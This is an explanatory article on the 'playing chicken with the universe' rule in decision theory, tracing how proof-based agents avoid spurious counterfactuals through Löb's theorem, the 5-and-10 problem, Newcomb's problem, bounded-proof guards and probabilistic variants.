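# Playing chicken with the universe: must an agent not know its own decision in advance?

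## Why is it a problem for an agent to be able to prove what it will do?

"Playing chicken with the universe" is a rule in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions given its beliefs and goals. The rule applies to an idealised agent, a computer program that chooses by proving theorems about itself. If the program ever proves that it will not take a certain action, it must take that action at once. Vladimir Nesov, one of a group who discussed decision theory on the forum LessWrong and a mailing list, worked out the rule in 2011. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, later studied it. Philosophers have been arguing for longer about nearly the same question, whether a person can deliberate about an action when she already knows whether she will take it.

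The rule, which at first looks like a way of doing stupid things on purpose, makes sense only as a guard against a particular failure. An agent that can prove too much about itself may take five dollars when it could have had ten, based on a correct proof that five is the better choice.

### An agent that proves things about its own output

*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes the setting with two programs. The agent program, A, returns an action. The world program, U, contains and runs A, then returns the agent's utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is by the agent's own standard. A has the source code of both programs. The world has no randomness and no hidden parts, so "A()=a", which means that A returns action a, is a mathematical statement that is true or false before either program runs.

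Slepnev's agent, A, looks for proofs of sentences of the form "A()=a implies U()=u", for different actions a and utilities u. When the search ends, it returns the action with the highest utility it found. A returns only one of these actions, so the sentences about all the others start from a false premise. The agent still uses them as its stand-in for "if I did this, that would happen".

This odd way of choosing grew out of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) for an AI that knows its own source code and must choose an output. Its supporters think the standard theories go wrong when somebody else can predict the agent or run a copy of it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each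 gets 1; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. An agent using causal decision theory, which counts only what an action physically causes, treats the other program's move as fixed. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p+1, so both programs defect and get 1 each. A UDT agent instead considers what follows if *this algorithm* returns "cooperate". Since the two programs must return the same answer, it compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. Many decision theorists, however, think defecting is rational even here. A UDT agent also chooses a whole policy in advance. An agent whose policy is never to pay blackmailers does better than one that pays once threatened, because a blackmailer who can read its code will leave it alone.

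This is why conditionals about the agent's own output, such as "A()=a implies U()=u", are of interest. Such a conditional covers every consequence of the algorithm returning a, whether through the agent's own actions, a copy or a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are, because the proof accounts for them. Slepnev's test case was Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box containing a thousand dollars. In the program version, U calls A once to fill the boxes and again to pay out. Short proofs show that taking only the closed box implies U()=1,000,000 and that taking both implies U()=1,000.

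Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, concedes that in well-behaved worlds an agent can get the right values by doing something close to cutting A out of U by hand and plugging in each action. But this requires somebody to have already found every part of the world that computes what A computes, and the aim is to understand agents that can find those parts for themselves.

### What the agent's proofs are made of

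Proofs need a formal system, S, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules that lets a machine check a proof line by line. S is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode source code and the steps of a computation, so a sentence like "A()=5" can be translated into arithmetic. Numbers can also encode proofs, so PA can express statements about what PA proves. □P stands for the sentence "S proves P".

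S is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves about the numbers is true. Soundness is the stronger property, because a system can prove falsehoods without contradicting itself. For example, if PA is consistent, then PA plus the axiom that PA proves a contradiction is also consistent, but that axiom is false. The two properties are easy to mix up. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, first wrote "inconsistent" in a proof where he needed "unsound", and corrected it after a reader noticed.

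An agent that has searched for a proof for a million steps without finding one may still find one later, so it never learns that it can stop. Slepnev's 2011 agent therefore has a provability oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines in one step whether S proves a given sentence. Such a device cannot be built, but Soares and Fallenstein consider this acceptable because they want a definition of choosing well and do not intend to run it.

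### If false, then anything

"Implies" in these proofs is the logician's arrow, →, which means a good deal less than the English "if". Whether the arrow holds between two statements depends only on whether each of them is true:

| A takes the ten dollars | A gets 0 | "A takes the ten dollars → A gets 0" |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

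The trouble sits in the bottom two rows. If A does not take the ten dollars, then "if A takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true, and so is "if A takes the ten, it gets a million". Provability behaves the same way. Once S proves A()≠10, one further line of logic yields A()=10 → U()=u for any u whatever. A conditional that is true or provable only because the agent does not take the action is a spurious counterfactual. (Probabilities offer no easy way out, since conditioning on an action that has probability zero means dividing by zero.)

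A spurious counterfactual can make an action look better than it is, as well as worse. Soares and Fallenstein consider running the proof search on a program that always returns Low. Low is worth 1, Med would be worth 2 and High would be worth 3. S proves that the program never returns Med, so S also proves that Med would bring 3, and the search may identify Med as the best policy.

This can harm an agent only if S can prove which actions the agent will not take. Löb's theorem shows that S can prove such things even though A's actions depend on what S proves about them.

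### Löb's theorem

In 1955, Martin Löb proved that if S proves □P → P, then S proves P. His theorem answered a question from the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable.

S can prove □P → P only for those P that it can prove outright. This is surprising because, as an essay in Inference explains, if the axioms are sound then anything provable is true, so □P → P is true for every P. To see why S cannot prove more, suppose S proves □P → P, and add "not P" to S as an extra axiom. The enlarged system proves that S does not prove P. But if S does not prove P, then adding "not P" to S cannot produce a contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system strong enough for arithmetic can do this only if it is inconsistent. So S together with "not P" is contradictory, which means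 S proves P.

If S can prove "if there is a proof that A takes the five dollars, then A takes the five dollars", then there is a proof that A takes the five dollars.

### The five and the ten

In the 5-and-10 problem, A can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and U returns the value of the bill A takes, so A should take the ten. S proves A()=5 → U()=5 and A()=10 → U()=10 directly from U's code.

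For each bill, Benson-Tilsen's agent goes through a list of possible utilities in order, asking the oracle about each ("does S prove that A()=10 implies U()=0?") and recording the first one that gets a yes. It then takes the bill with the higher recorded utility, or the ten if they tie. Suppose its list for the five starts with 5 and its list for the ten starts with 0. S can then prove every line of the following derivation. Benson-Tilsen's stars mark the lines whose proofs in S use the order of the agent's search.

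1. A()=5 → U()=5. The code of U shows this.
2. □(A()=5 → U()=5). Whatever S proves, S also proves to be provable.
3. (★) A writes down 5 for the five-dollar bill. The oracle answers yes to this question, and A asks it first.
4. □(A()=5) → □(A()≠10). A returns only one action, and S knows it.
5. □(A()=5) → □(A()=10 → U()=0). If false, then anything.
6. (★) □(A()=5) → A writes down 0 for the ten-dollar bill. Here too the oracle answers yes, and A asks this question first.
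7. □(A()=5) → A()=5. Five is more than nothing, so A takes the five.
8. A()=5, by Löb's theorem.

The step from one □ to another in lines 4 and 5 uses the standard fact that if S proves both P → Q and P, it proves Q, and S can prove this about itself. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic text, lists this fact among the Hilbert-Bernays-Löb conditions, along with the one that justifies line 2.

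S is sound, so A does take the five. S proves that A does not take the ten, so it also proves that taking the ten yields 0. The oracle says yes to A's first question about the ten, and A writes down 0, compares it with 5, and takes the five. "Taking the ten yields 10" also has a proof, but A stopped asking before it got that far. Every sentence A relied on is true, including "taking the ten yields 0", which A made true by acting on it.

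### Why the order matters

The starred lines pass from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds this proof before any rival". If that step were always valid, the same argument would work with the two bills swapped. From □(A()=10), S would prove □(A()=5 → U()=0), then that A writes down 0 for the five, then A()=10, and by Löb's theorem S would prove that A takes the ten. S would then prove both A()=5 and A()=10, a contradiction. So a starred step in S must rest on information about the search. With the lists given above, the swapped argument fails. A checks the value 5 first for the five, so it writes down 5, and S cannot rule out that A writes down 0 for the ten.

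Benson-Tilsen also proves which action such an agent takes for any lists. With the two bills, A takes the five if the first utility on its list for the ten is lower than both 5 and the first utility on its list for the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten. If both lists start with 0, for example, A takes the ten, but for a bad reason. S proves A()=10 by the same circular route, and A passes over the five because "taking the five yields 0".

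An agent can also fall into the trap without any starred steps, if its code treats the two bills unequally. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that spends a long time looking for a proof that the five yields x and the ten yields y, for x and y among 0, 5 and 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "A()=5 → U()=5, and A()=10 → U()=0". If S proves P, the agent, given enough time, finds the proof and takes the five. The first half of P is then true because the five pays 5, and the second half is true because the agent does not take the ten. This reasoning can be carried out in S, so S proves □P → P, and hence P, and the agent takes the five. More search time does not help, because with enough of it the agent is certain to find the spurious proof.

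Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", because only the default action breaks the symmetry between the bills. An agent that searched for proofs from shortest to longest, and acted on the first ones it found about both bills, would take the ten in this case because the genuine proofs are very short. Demski and Garrabrant don't find this very reassuring. If U were replaced with a program that paid exactly the same but was harder to analyze, the genuine proofs would get longer, while the spurious proof would stay about as short because it bypasses the complicated part.

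*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, a post on LessWrong, gives a simpler form of the default version. An agent must choose between drinking coffee and killing itself, and its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink the coffee. If P is the statement that the agent kills itself, □P → P holds by the agent's design, so P follows by Löb's theorem and the agent dies. This rule is plainly mad, and the post argues that "take the five if you can prove it is better" contains the same rule. Another LessWrong post, *pitfalls with proofs*, imagines a robot that obeys every proof about what it will do, and concludes that such proofs could make it take any action. That overstates the danger, since a consistent S cannot prove both that the robot takes the five and that it takes the ten. But which action gets the proof depends on how the robot's code is written, not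 on the action's merits.

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs threaten UDT. The agent in the post's example accepts a proof from outside, checks it, and takes an action if the proof validly shows that action to be best. A malicious supplier can then give the agent a proof that is both valid and spurious, and more careful checking would not protect the agent.

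People do not seem to get into this kind of trouble. Someone who is sure she will take the ten dollars may think that if she took the five, she would have to be blind, as Demski and Garrabrant put it. This absurd picture does no damage, because she is taking the ten. The formal agent can have an equally absurd picture of taking the ten, and take the five because of it. The case interests Demski and Garrabrant because it shows how unclear the idea of an action's consequences is, even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum. They do not study it out of worry that future machines will stumble over inferences about their own actions.

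The natural repair is to keep the honest conditionals and discard the spurious ones. Slepnev calls them "serious" and "silly", but concedes that he cannot say exactly what separates them. A reader of the 2011 post proposed that a conditional is silly if the most economical way to prove it is to disprove its premise or to prove its conclusion outright. The reply in the comments was that someone could change the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and the Löbian problem would return. Any guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on the exact order in which proofs come up. Nesov's rule makes the agent behave so that a sound S never proves A()≠a for any available action a, which avoids having to sort the conditionals.

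## What does the rule tell the agent to do, and what does it achieve?

The rule began as a fix for a problem raised by Nesov's earlier post *Controlling constant programs*. If an agent proved two different payoffs for the same action, say 1,000 and 2,000, it could also prove that taking the action leads to a contradiction, which, according to the post, normally can't happen. A reader asked why not, since deriving a contradiction from an assumption is the standard way to refute it. The reply conceded that this can happen, but such a refutation lets in spurious counterfactuals. The suggested fix was to make the agent take any action as soon as it proves that it won't.

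In a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov dates the explicit rule to April 2011, when it was worded "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The agents then under discussion had no oracle, and he wasn't sure anyone had published a proof using the rule. Later that year, Slepnev posted a thought experiment with an oracle. Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much nicer result there, and Slepnev wrote it up within days. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, a 2012 post that works out Slepnev's proofs in full, credits him with the phrase "playing chicken with the universe".

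### Three steps

Slepnev's agent works as follows.

1. For each available action a, A asks the oracle whether S proves A()≠a. As soon as the oracle says yes for some a, A returns a and stops.
2. For each action a, A looks for a utility u such that S proves A()=a → U()=u. If some action has no such u, A gives up.
3. A returns the action with the highest utility from step 2.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and whoever swerves loses. Slepnev's agent, A, is like a driver who never swerves. If S proves that A won't take some action, A takes it, which makes what S proved false. A sound S proves no falsehoods, so it never proves that A won't take an action, and A never has to act on the rule.

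Suppose S proves A()≠a for at least one available action a. Step 1 stops at the first such action it finds, say b, and A returns b. But S proves A()≠b, which is false, so S is unsound. The order in which A goes through the actions doesn't matter. A sound S therefore can't prove A()≠a for any available action a. If there are at least two available actions, it can't prove A()=a for any a either, because it could then prove that A doesn't return the others.

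So step 1 never returns anything. It still matters, because an agent without it would be a different program, and S could prove different things about that program. The circular proof in the 5-and-10 problem started from □(A()=5) and derived A()=5, which is the form Löb's theorem requires. With the rule in place, □(A()=5) still gives □(A()≠10), but step 1 then makes A take the ten (if it checks the ten first). S can therefore prove □(A()=5) → A()=10, but Löb's theorem doesn't apply to that implication.

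Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, compares the rule to the classic argument that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. If a Universal Predictor could do this, somebody could write a program that runs the Predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicted, so the Predictor can't exist. Nesov uses the term "diagonal step" for a program's checking for a prediction of its own output and then doing something else. Unlike the Predictor, S does exist, and it can stay correct about A because it neither proves nor disproves that A takes any particular action.

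*A solution to spurious counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post from 2023, reached the same idea independently, and Nesov told its author that the idea already had a name. The post includes a joke version for humans. You list your options, and if you conclude flatly that you won't do one of them, you have to do it. Someone walking by a lake and deciding how best to enjoy the park therefore can't dismiss a swim with "I'm not the kind of person who jumps into lakes". She has to think about what the swim would be like. The post advises choosing the list with care, because anyone who includes screaming in public and then concludes that they would never do it has to do it.

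### Newcomb's problem, worked through

Slepnev's example is again the program version of Newcomb's problem, in which U calls A once to fill the boxes and once to pay out. Action 1 is taking only the closed box, and action 2 is taking both. Two lemmas show that the agent gets the million.

**Lemma 1.** S proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 → U()=1,000.

Suppose A()=1. The first call returns 1, so the closed box contains 1,000,000. The second call also returns 1, so U pays out only the 1,000,000 in the closed box. Now suppose A()=2. The closed box is empty, so U pays out only 1,000.

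This proof uses only U's code and the fact that A returns the same answer both times. It doesn't depend on how A chooses. Because A consults an oracle, proving in S that its answers match requires an assumption, and Slepnev thought it would be enough to assume that the oracle always answers the same question the same way. The predictor also doesn't have to run A itself. In one version of the problem in *Controlling constant programs*, it runs a program with quite different code that is known to return the same output. If S can prove that the outputs match, Lemma 1 still holds, with a longer proof.

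**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action.

Suppose S proves A()=1 → U()=42. By Lemma 1, S also proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000. U returns only one number, so A()=1 leads to a contradiction, and S proves A()≠1. Step 1 then makes A return an action that S has proved it doesn't return. A sound S can't prove a false statement, so S doesn't prove A()=1 → U()=42. The same argument applies to any other wrong number and to action 2.

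Step 2 therefore finds 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, and A takes one box. The order of the search no longer matters, because S proves only one utility for each action. Nesov points out that without step 1, the agent might first find proofs of A()=1 → U()=0 and A()=2 → U()=1,000. It would then take both boxes, which would make the first conditional true.

A reader asked what purpose A served, since a program that simply returns 1 also gets the million. Slepnev answered that the same A works for many different U's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program, for example, S can prove from U's code that cooperating brings 2 and defecting brings 1. The argument for Lemma 2 also applies here, so A cooperates.

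### Why consistency is not enough

In the first draft, Slepnev wrote that S would be inconsistent if A returned 1 after S had proved A()≠1. But S would be inconsistent only if it also proved A()=1, and A returning 1 doesn't guarantee that S can prove it.

Suppose A checks action 2 before action 1. To prove that step 1 returns 1, S must prove that A gets past action 2, which means proving that S does not prove A()≠2. An inconsistent system proves everything, so S would then be proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if S is consistent. S might therefore prove the falsehood A()≠1 without contradicting itself.

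The discussion under Slepnev's post established how strong an assumption about S is needed when there are two actions. For the action that A checks first, it is enough that S is consistent. If S proves A()≠a for that action, S also proves that such a proof exists, and therefore that A returns a, which is a contradiction. For the other action, S together with the axiom that S is consistent must be consistent. This assumption is weaker than soundness, and *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* makes it about PA.

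The difference can cost the agent money. Let S be the earlier example of a consistent but unsound system, PA plus the axiom that PA proves a contradiction. S proves that S is inconsistent, and so that S proves everything, including that A won't take the first action on its list. S therefore proves that step 1 returns the first action, and so that A doesn't take the second. But S is in fact consistent, so when A asks the oracle whether S proves that A won't take the first action, the oracle answers no. It answers yes for the second action, so A takes that one, regardless of the payoff. If the second action is taking both boxes, the agent gets 1,000.

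S also can't prove Lemma 2, since the lemma lists sentences that S doesn't prove. But a proof that A takes one box can use a stronger theory, such as the standard axioms of set theory when S is PA. Such a proof doesn't trigger step 1, which checks only for proofs in S. One reader thought that the lemma's unprovability in S invalidated the whole result, arguing that any system that proves A()=1 also proves A()≠2 and so would trigger step 1. That would be true if A used that system as its S.

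### What "best" means now

Spurious counterfactuals also make it hard to define what makes a decision best. An earlier agent of Slepnev's looked only for proofs up to a certain length, but that length was an arbitrary constant in its code that nobody could derive from U.

With the chicken rule in place, Slepnev defines A as taking whichever action S proves to be best, if there is one. The definition makes sense for worlds other than Newcomb's, because the argument for Lemma 2 works for any U. If S is sound, it can't prove two different utilities for the same action, so there are no wrong ones to discard.

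In other words, S never proves A()≠a, so adding the sentence A()=a to S never produces a contradiction. The agent gets a consistent theory of what follows from each of its actions, including the ones it won't take. A commenter on the post first called this a solution to a long-standing problem, then became less enthusiastic. One could get much the same effect by replacing A with an equivalent program that S can't understand, but that would require finding every place in the world that depends on A, which was already the hard part of the problem. The commenter suggested that the agent might avoid the need for this replacement by making itself incomprehensible to S, which is roughly what the chicken rule does.

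The chicken rule guarantees that every action is still available for the comparison in step 3. A reader proposed a less strange alternative, which is to drop step 1 and have A ignore any action that S has ruled out. But if S proves A()=1, action 1 is the only one left, and the agent takes it regardless of its payoff. A reply under the post said that such an agent asks "What do the laws of nature say I'm going to do?" when it should be asking what to do.

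### When S proves no utility

The definition of "best" only helps if S proves a utility for every action. If it doesn't, Slepnev's agent stops at step 2, where his instructions are to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". It's easy to write a U that causes this. Slepnev had only shown that A avoids it in Newcomb's problem, and sketched why it would in some similar cases.

Slepnev hoped that the worlds in which A doesn't cry would roughly match the intuitive idea of a fair decision problem, one where the agent's action alone determines its utility. He admitted that he had no strong argument for this match. A world that rewards an agent for having a particular source code, whatever action the code returns, isn't fair in this sense. Slepnev thought such worlds were poor tests, because for any decision theory one can invent a world that punishes agents who follow it.

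Some of the excluded worlds are ordinary. If A plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a different program, its payoff depends on what that program does, and S may be unable to prove how the payoff varies with A's action. A reader suggested assigning a utility of 0 to any action whose utility S can't prove. Slepnev agreed that the agent would then run, but he was uncomfortable calling it optimal, because such worlds often come from games between unlike players and he didn't want to suggest that he had a good solution for those.

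The agent in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* always takes one of two actions, C or D. After the chicken step, it takes C if PA proves that C has the higher payoff, and otherwise takes D. In a simple choice between two fixed payoffs, it takes C exactly when C has the higher payoff, and it cooperates with itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But it also takes D whenever PA can't prove which action is better, and the lack of a proof is little reason to prefer D. The post ends with open questions, including whether some theorem shows that the agent is optimal.

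### Is there any other way to win?

In 2014, Benson-Tilsen proved a theorem of roughly this kind about agents like the one in the 5-and-10 problem. These agents work down a list of possible utilities for each action and have no chicken step. The question is how a designer should order the lists if she knows which actions are available and which utilities are possible, but not which action yields which utility.

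The theorem assumes that there are finitely many actions and that the payoff depends only on the action, so two agents who act alike get the same payoff. It also assumes that the world is transparent, meaning that S can prove the correct payoff for each action, and that the agent's search order is simple and S can reason about it. This is the kind of self-knowledge that caused the trouble with the two bills.

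Only the first entry on each list matters, because the agent records either that entry or the action's true payoff. Let u(a) be the true payoff of action a, and f(a) the first utility on its list. S proves the true payoff, so the search never goes past u(a). If the search stops before u(a), S has proved two different payoffs for a. S therefore proves A()≠a, and from that it proves every payoff for a, including f(a). The oracle then answers yes to the first question, so the search stops at f(a).

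Now suppose the designer starts every list with a number higher than any possible payoff, which Benson-Tilsen writes as ∞. (If there is a highest possible payoff, starting with that also works.) If S proved A()≠a for some action a, the agent would record ∞ for a, and would then take an action marked ∞. But the agent records ∞ only for actions that S has ruled out, so it would be taking an action that S had proved it doesn't take. That can't happen if S is sound. The search order therefore works like the chicken rule, by making the agent contradict S if S rules out any action. Since this never happens, the agent records the true payoffs and takes the best action.

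With the two bills, the first entries have these effects:

| First utility tried for the five | First utility tried for the ten | A records for the five | A records for the ten | A takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | the five |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | the ten |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 10 | the ten |

The top two rows are the familiar cases, in which the agent falls into the trap or takes the ten by luck. In the bottom row, S cannot prove that taking the ten yields 100. If it could, it would also prove that A doesn't take the ten, and the agent would take one of the bills marked 100 and prove S wrong. So the oracle answers no to 100 for each bill, and the agent tries lower values until it reaches the real ones.

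Other orders can work in particular worlds, as the middle row shows, but they can't guarantee the best result. Let a be the action with the lowest first entry, f(a), after applying the agent's fixed rule for breaking ties. Suppose that f(a) is less than some possible payoff y, and that another action b pays y, which the designer can't rule out. If S proves A()≠a, the agent records f(a) for a and either y or f(b) for b. Either way b ranks higher, so the agent doesn't take a. This reasoning can be carried out in S, so S proves □(A()≠a) → A()≠a, and by Löb's theorem it proves A()≠a. The agent will therefore never take a, even if a pays a thousand times more than b. To rule this out for every possible assignment of payoffs, the designer has to start every list at or above the highest possible payoff.

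Benson-Tilsen's condition for taking the five is a case of a rule that covers any number of actions. An action b dominates an action a if u(b) and f(b) are both higher than f(a). The agent takes the one action that dominates every better-paying action and that no worse-paying action dominates. For example, the five dominates the ten with the lists in the top row of the table.

Benson-Tilsen's heading "Playing chicken is the only way to win" is true of a particular kind of agent, whose designer can change only the order of its lists. It doesn't follow that every good agent needs an explicit chicken step, and the winning agent in the theorem doesn't have one. A commenter on *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* says that later versions of the theory, written in provability logic (the modal logic of □), don't need the rule either. Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unattractive because the agent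 seems to be deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and claims only "some small evidence" that this may be unavoidable for an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

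## What becomes of the rule when the agent has limited time or only probabilities?

No real program has an oracle, and without one the rule can't keep A's action unprovable. If A stops after a finite search, its run is finite, and S can prove what A returns by writing out that run step by step, however A chooses its action. According to Nesov, the best one can hope for is that A doesn't find such a proof before it acts.

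### A guard of limited length

In Newcomb's problem, the two genuine conditionals have short proofs that don't depend on how A works internally. Let L be the length of the longer proof. If A searches proofs in order of length, it will have found both conditionals once it has checked every proof up to length L, and it can then decide. It needs protection from proofs about its own action only up to that point.

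Nesov's "finite diagonal step" provides the protection. Before deciding, A checks every proof up to length M, which is slightly more than 2L. If one proves A()≠a for some action a, A takes a at once.

The factor of two comes from joining two proofs. If S has a proof, no longer than L, of the spurious conditional A()=1 → U()=0, it can be combined with the genuine proof of A()=1 → U()=1,000,000, also no longer than L. Since U returns only one number, a few more lines complete a proof of A()≠1, which is at most a few lines longer than 2L. The guard checks proofs up to that length and never triggers if S is sound, so no spurious conditional of this kind has a proof of length L or less. If L is 1,000 symbols and the extra lines take 50, a guard that checks proofs of up to 2,050 symbols is enough. Spurious conditionals may have longer proofs, but A acts before it reaches them.

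Nesov assumes that S is sound, though for this agent consistency is enough. With the oracle, a consistent S could still be wrong about A, because it couldn't verify the oracle's "no" answers. Without the oracle, S can verify A's whole run. If A found a proof of A()≠1 and returned 1, S could also prove A()=1 by writing out the run, which would make S inconsistent. A doesn't learn its real action in advance because the written-out run includes a check of every proof up to length M, and so is vastly longer than any proof A examines.

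The guard takes a lot of computation because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Doubling the length squares the number that A has to check, so if there are a billion candidates of length L, there are a billion billion of length 2L.

A commenter under Nesov's post pointed out that L could depend on M, because M is part of A's source code and changing it may change the length of proofs about A. Nesov agreed that this was possible, and said that the method needs an L that is still an upper bound after M has been set. In his example it is, because the proofs don't involve A's internal workings. They might have to if, for example, the predictor ran a different program and S had to prove that that program's output matched A's. Suppose that L is 1,000 plus the number of digits in M. Then M = 2,100 is enough, because L is 1,004 and 2L + 50 is 2,058. But if L is 1,000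 plus half of M, then 2L is 2,000 plus M, so no value of M is large enough.

The order of the search matters too. In a reply to a reader of *Decision Theory*, a 2018 post he wrote with abramdemski, Garrabrant pointed out that the chicken rule was developed for an agent that has every consequence of what it has proved. A prover that finds theorems haphazardly might prove "I take the five and 1+1=2" without ever proving "I take the five". The rule checks only for the second sentence, so it isn't triggered, but the first is enough to complete the circular argument. Nesov's agent is less vulnerable because it searches proofs by length and reaches the simpler sentence within a few more lines. A practical theorem prover lacks this protection because it skips most proofs to save time.

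### Racing the two proofs

The 2023 post that rediscovered the chicken rule has a version that doesn't need L in advance. For each action a, A searches through proofs in order of length for either a proof that a yields some particular utility or a proof that A()≠a. If it finds the proof of A()≠a first, A takes a. If it finds the utility proof first, A records the utility and moves on to the next action. Once it has a utility for every action, it takes the action with the highest one.

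If S is consistent, the shortest proof of A()≠a must then be longer than the shortest proof that assigns a utility to a. So A can't have derived that utility by proving A()≠a and then applying "if false, then anything", since such a proof would contain a shorter proof of A()≠a.

The post calls this Rosser's trick. In 1936, the logician J. Barkley Rosser strengthened Gödel's incompleteness theorem by using a sentence equivalent to "if S has a proof of this sentence, S has a shorter proof of its negation". This let him assume only that S is consistent, while Gödel had needed a stronger assumption.

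The guarantee is weaker than Nesov's. A stops looking for disproofs of a as soon as it has a utility for a, so it accepts a spurious proof that doesn't rely on a disproof of a and is shorter than the genuine one. The post suggests looking for disproofs a little longer, perhaps another 100 symbols. But the extra length needed depends on the length of the genuine proof, so L is needed again. The agent may also never halt if S proves no utility for one of the actions.

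Both methods assume that the genuine proofs are reasonably short. But a proof's length alone is a poor test of whether the conditional it proves is genuine. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a small world program meant to show this.

An agent that relies on someone else to search for proofs loses these protections. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, the malicious supplier can simply go through all proofs in order until it finds one that shows a chosen bad action to be best. If such a proof exists, the supplier finds it, A acts on it, and the spurious claim comes true because A took the bad action. S can prove this, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The search takes exponential time, and Slepnev asked whether a faster supplier could build the proof directly from the steps of Löb's theorem. A guard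 of fixed length wouldn't help much, since the supplied proof can be far longer than M.

### The version without a chicken step

Agents written in provability logic don't need a separate chicken step. Such an agent, A, goes through the possible utilities from best to worst. For each utility, it checks the actions in turn and takes the first one that S proves yields that utility. If S proved A()≠a, S would also prove that a yields the best possible utility. A would therefore take a, unless it had already found a proof that another action yields the best utility. *Musings on Exploration* calls this an implicit exploration step. The lists in Benson-Tilsen's theorem that start with a number higher than any payoff serve the same purpose.

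This agent can sometimes prove what it is going to do. Suppose 10 is the highest possible utility and A considers the ten-dollar bill before the five, so it first checks whether S proves that taking the ten yields 10. S does prove this, and can also prove that A's check succeeds, so S proves A()=10. S therefore proves A()≠5, and with it the spurious conditional "taking the five yields 10". This conditional does no harm, because A is already taking an action that yields the highest possible utility. The chicken rule forbids all such self-knowledge, so it is stricter than necessary for choosing correctly between the two bills.

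A commenter on the 2023 post says the result also holds without an oracle, by a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. These agents can still go wrong when the payoffs depend on what S proves.

### Dividing by zero

Most reasoning about the world gives probabilities, and an agent that uses them usually ranks its actions by expected utility. For the ten-dollar bill, it multiplies each possible utility u by the probability of getting u if it takes the ten, and adds up the results:

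EU(10) = Σ u × P(U()=u and A()=10) / P(A()=10)

The standard theory of probability gives probability 1 to every logical truth. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent that follows this theory and knows its own source code should therefore know its own action. If the action is taking the five, then P(A()=10) is 0, and so are the probabilities of "A takes the ten and gets 10" and "A takes the ten and gets nothing". Each fraction in the sum for the ten is then 0/0. The five has an expected utility of 5, but the ten's is undefined, so the agent can't compare them.

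In 2012, Benja Fallenstein adapted the chicken rule to this problem. Fallenstein's agent considers all sentences of arithmetic up to some enormous length, and every way of marking each of them true or false. Each such marking is a "logical world". The agent throws out any world that contradicts one of the first so many theorems of PA, where the cutoff is another enormous number, and gives the remaining worlds equal probability. It then chooses a policy, meaning a full list of what to do for each input it might receive, in two steps:

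1. If some policy has probability 0, follow that policy.
2. Otherwise, compute the expected utility of each policy, conditional on the agent's following it, and follow the best.

A toy version has only two sentences, "A takes the ten" and "U returns 10", and A's only alternative is to take the five and get 5. There are four ways to label the sentences true or false. PA proves that U returns 10 exactly when A takes the ten, which rules out the two labelings where one sentence is true and the other false. The remaining two get probability 1/2 each. Taking the ten has expected utility 10 and taking the five has expected utility 5, so A takes the ten. If the theorems on the list had also ruled out A's taking the ten, that action would have had probability 0 and A would have taken it in step 1.

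Step 1 never fires, for much the same reason as before. Suppose it fired for some policy. A goes through the policies in the same order whatever its input, so it would follow that policy on every input, and "A follows this policy" would be true. One logical world marks exactly the true sentences as true. PA proves only truths, so none of its theorems can rule this world out. Since there are finitely many worlds and they share the probability equally, this one has a probability above 0. A follows the policy in this world, so the policy also has a probability above 0, and step 1 can't have fired.

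This depends on cutting off the list of theorems. PA can simulate the agent, so a long enough list would include a proof of which policy the agent follows, and every other policy would have probability 0. With the cutoff, the agent is an ordinary program that always halts, though nobody could run it. Fallenstein chose equal probabilities for lack of a better idea and didn't know whether they were a good choice. Step 1 guarantees only that the expected utilities exist.

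### Almost zero

The rule is less reliable when an agent has a probability distribution over complete theories, each of which settles every sentence one way or the other. Benson-Tilsen warns that the rule of taking any action with probability 0 may then only ensure that each action has an infinitesimal probability, meaning one above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

The difficulty is that such a distribution can't always describe itself exactly. In the framework Benson-Tilsen has in mind, by Paul Christiano and others, the language contains a symbol for the distribution's own probabilities. The distribution can assign probability 1 to the symbol's value being within any margin of the true value, however small, but can't always assign probability 1 to the exact value.

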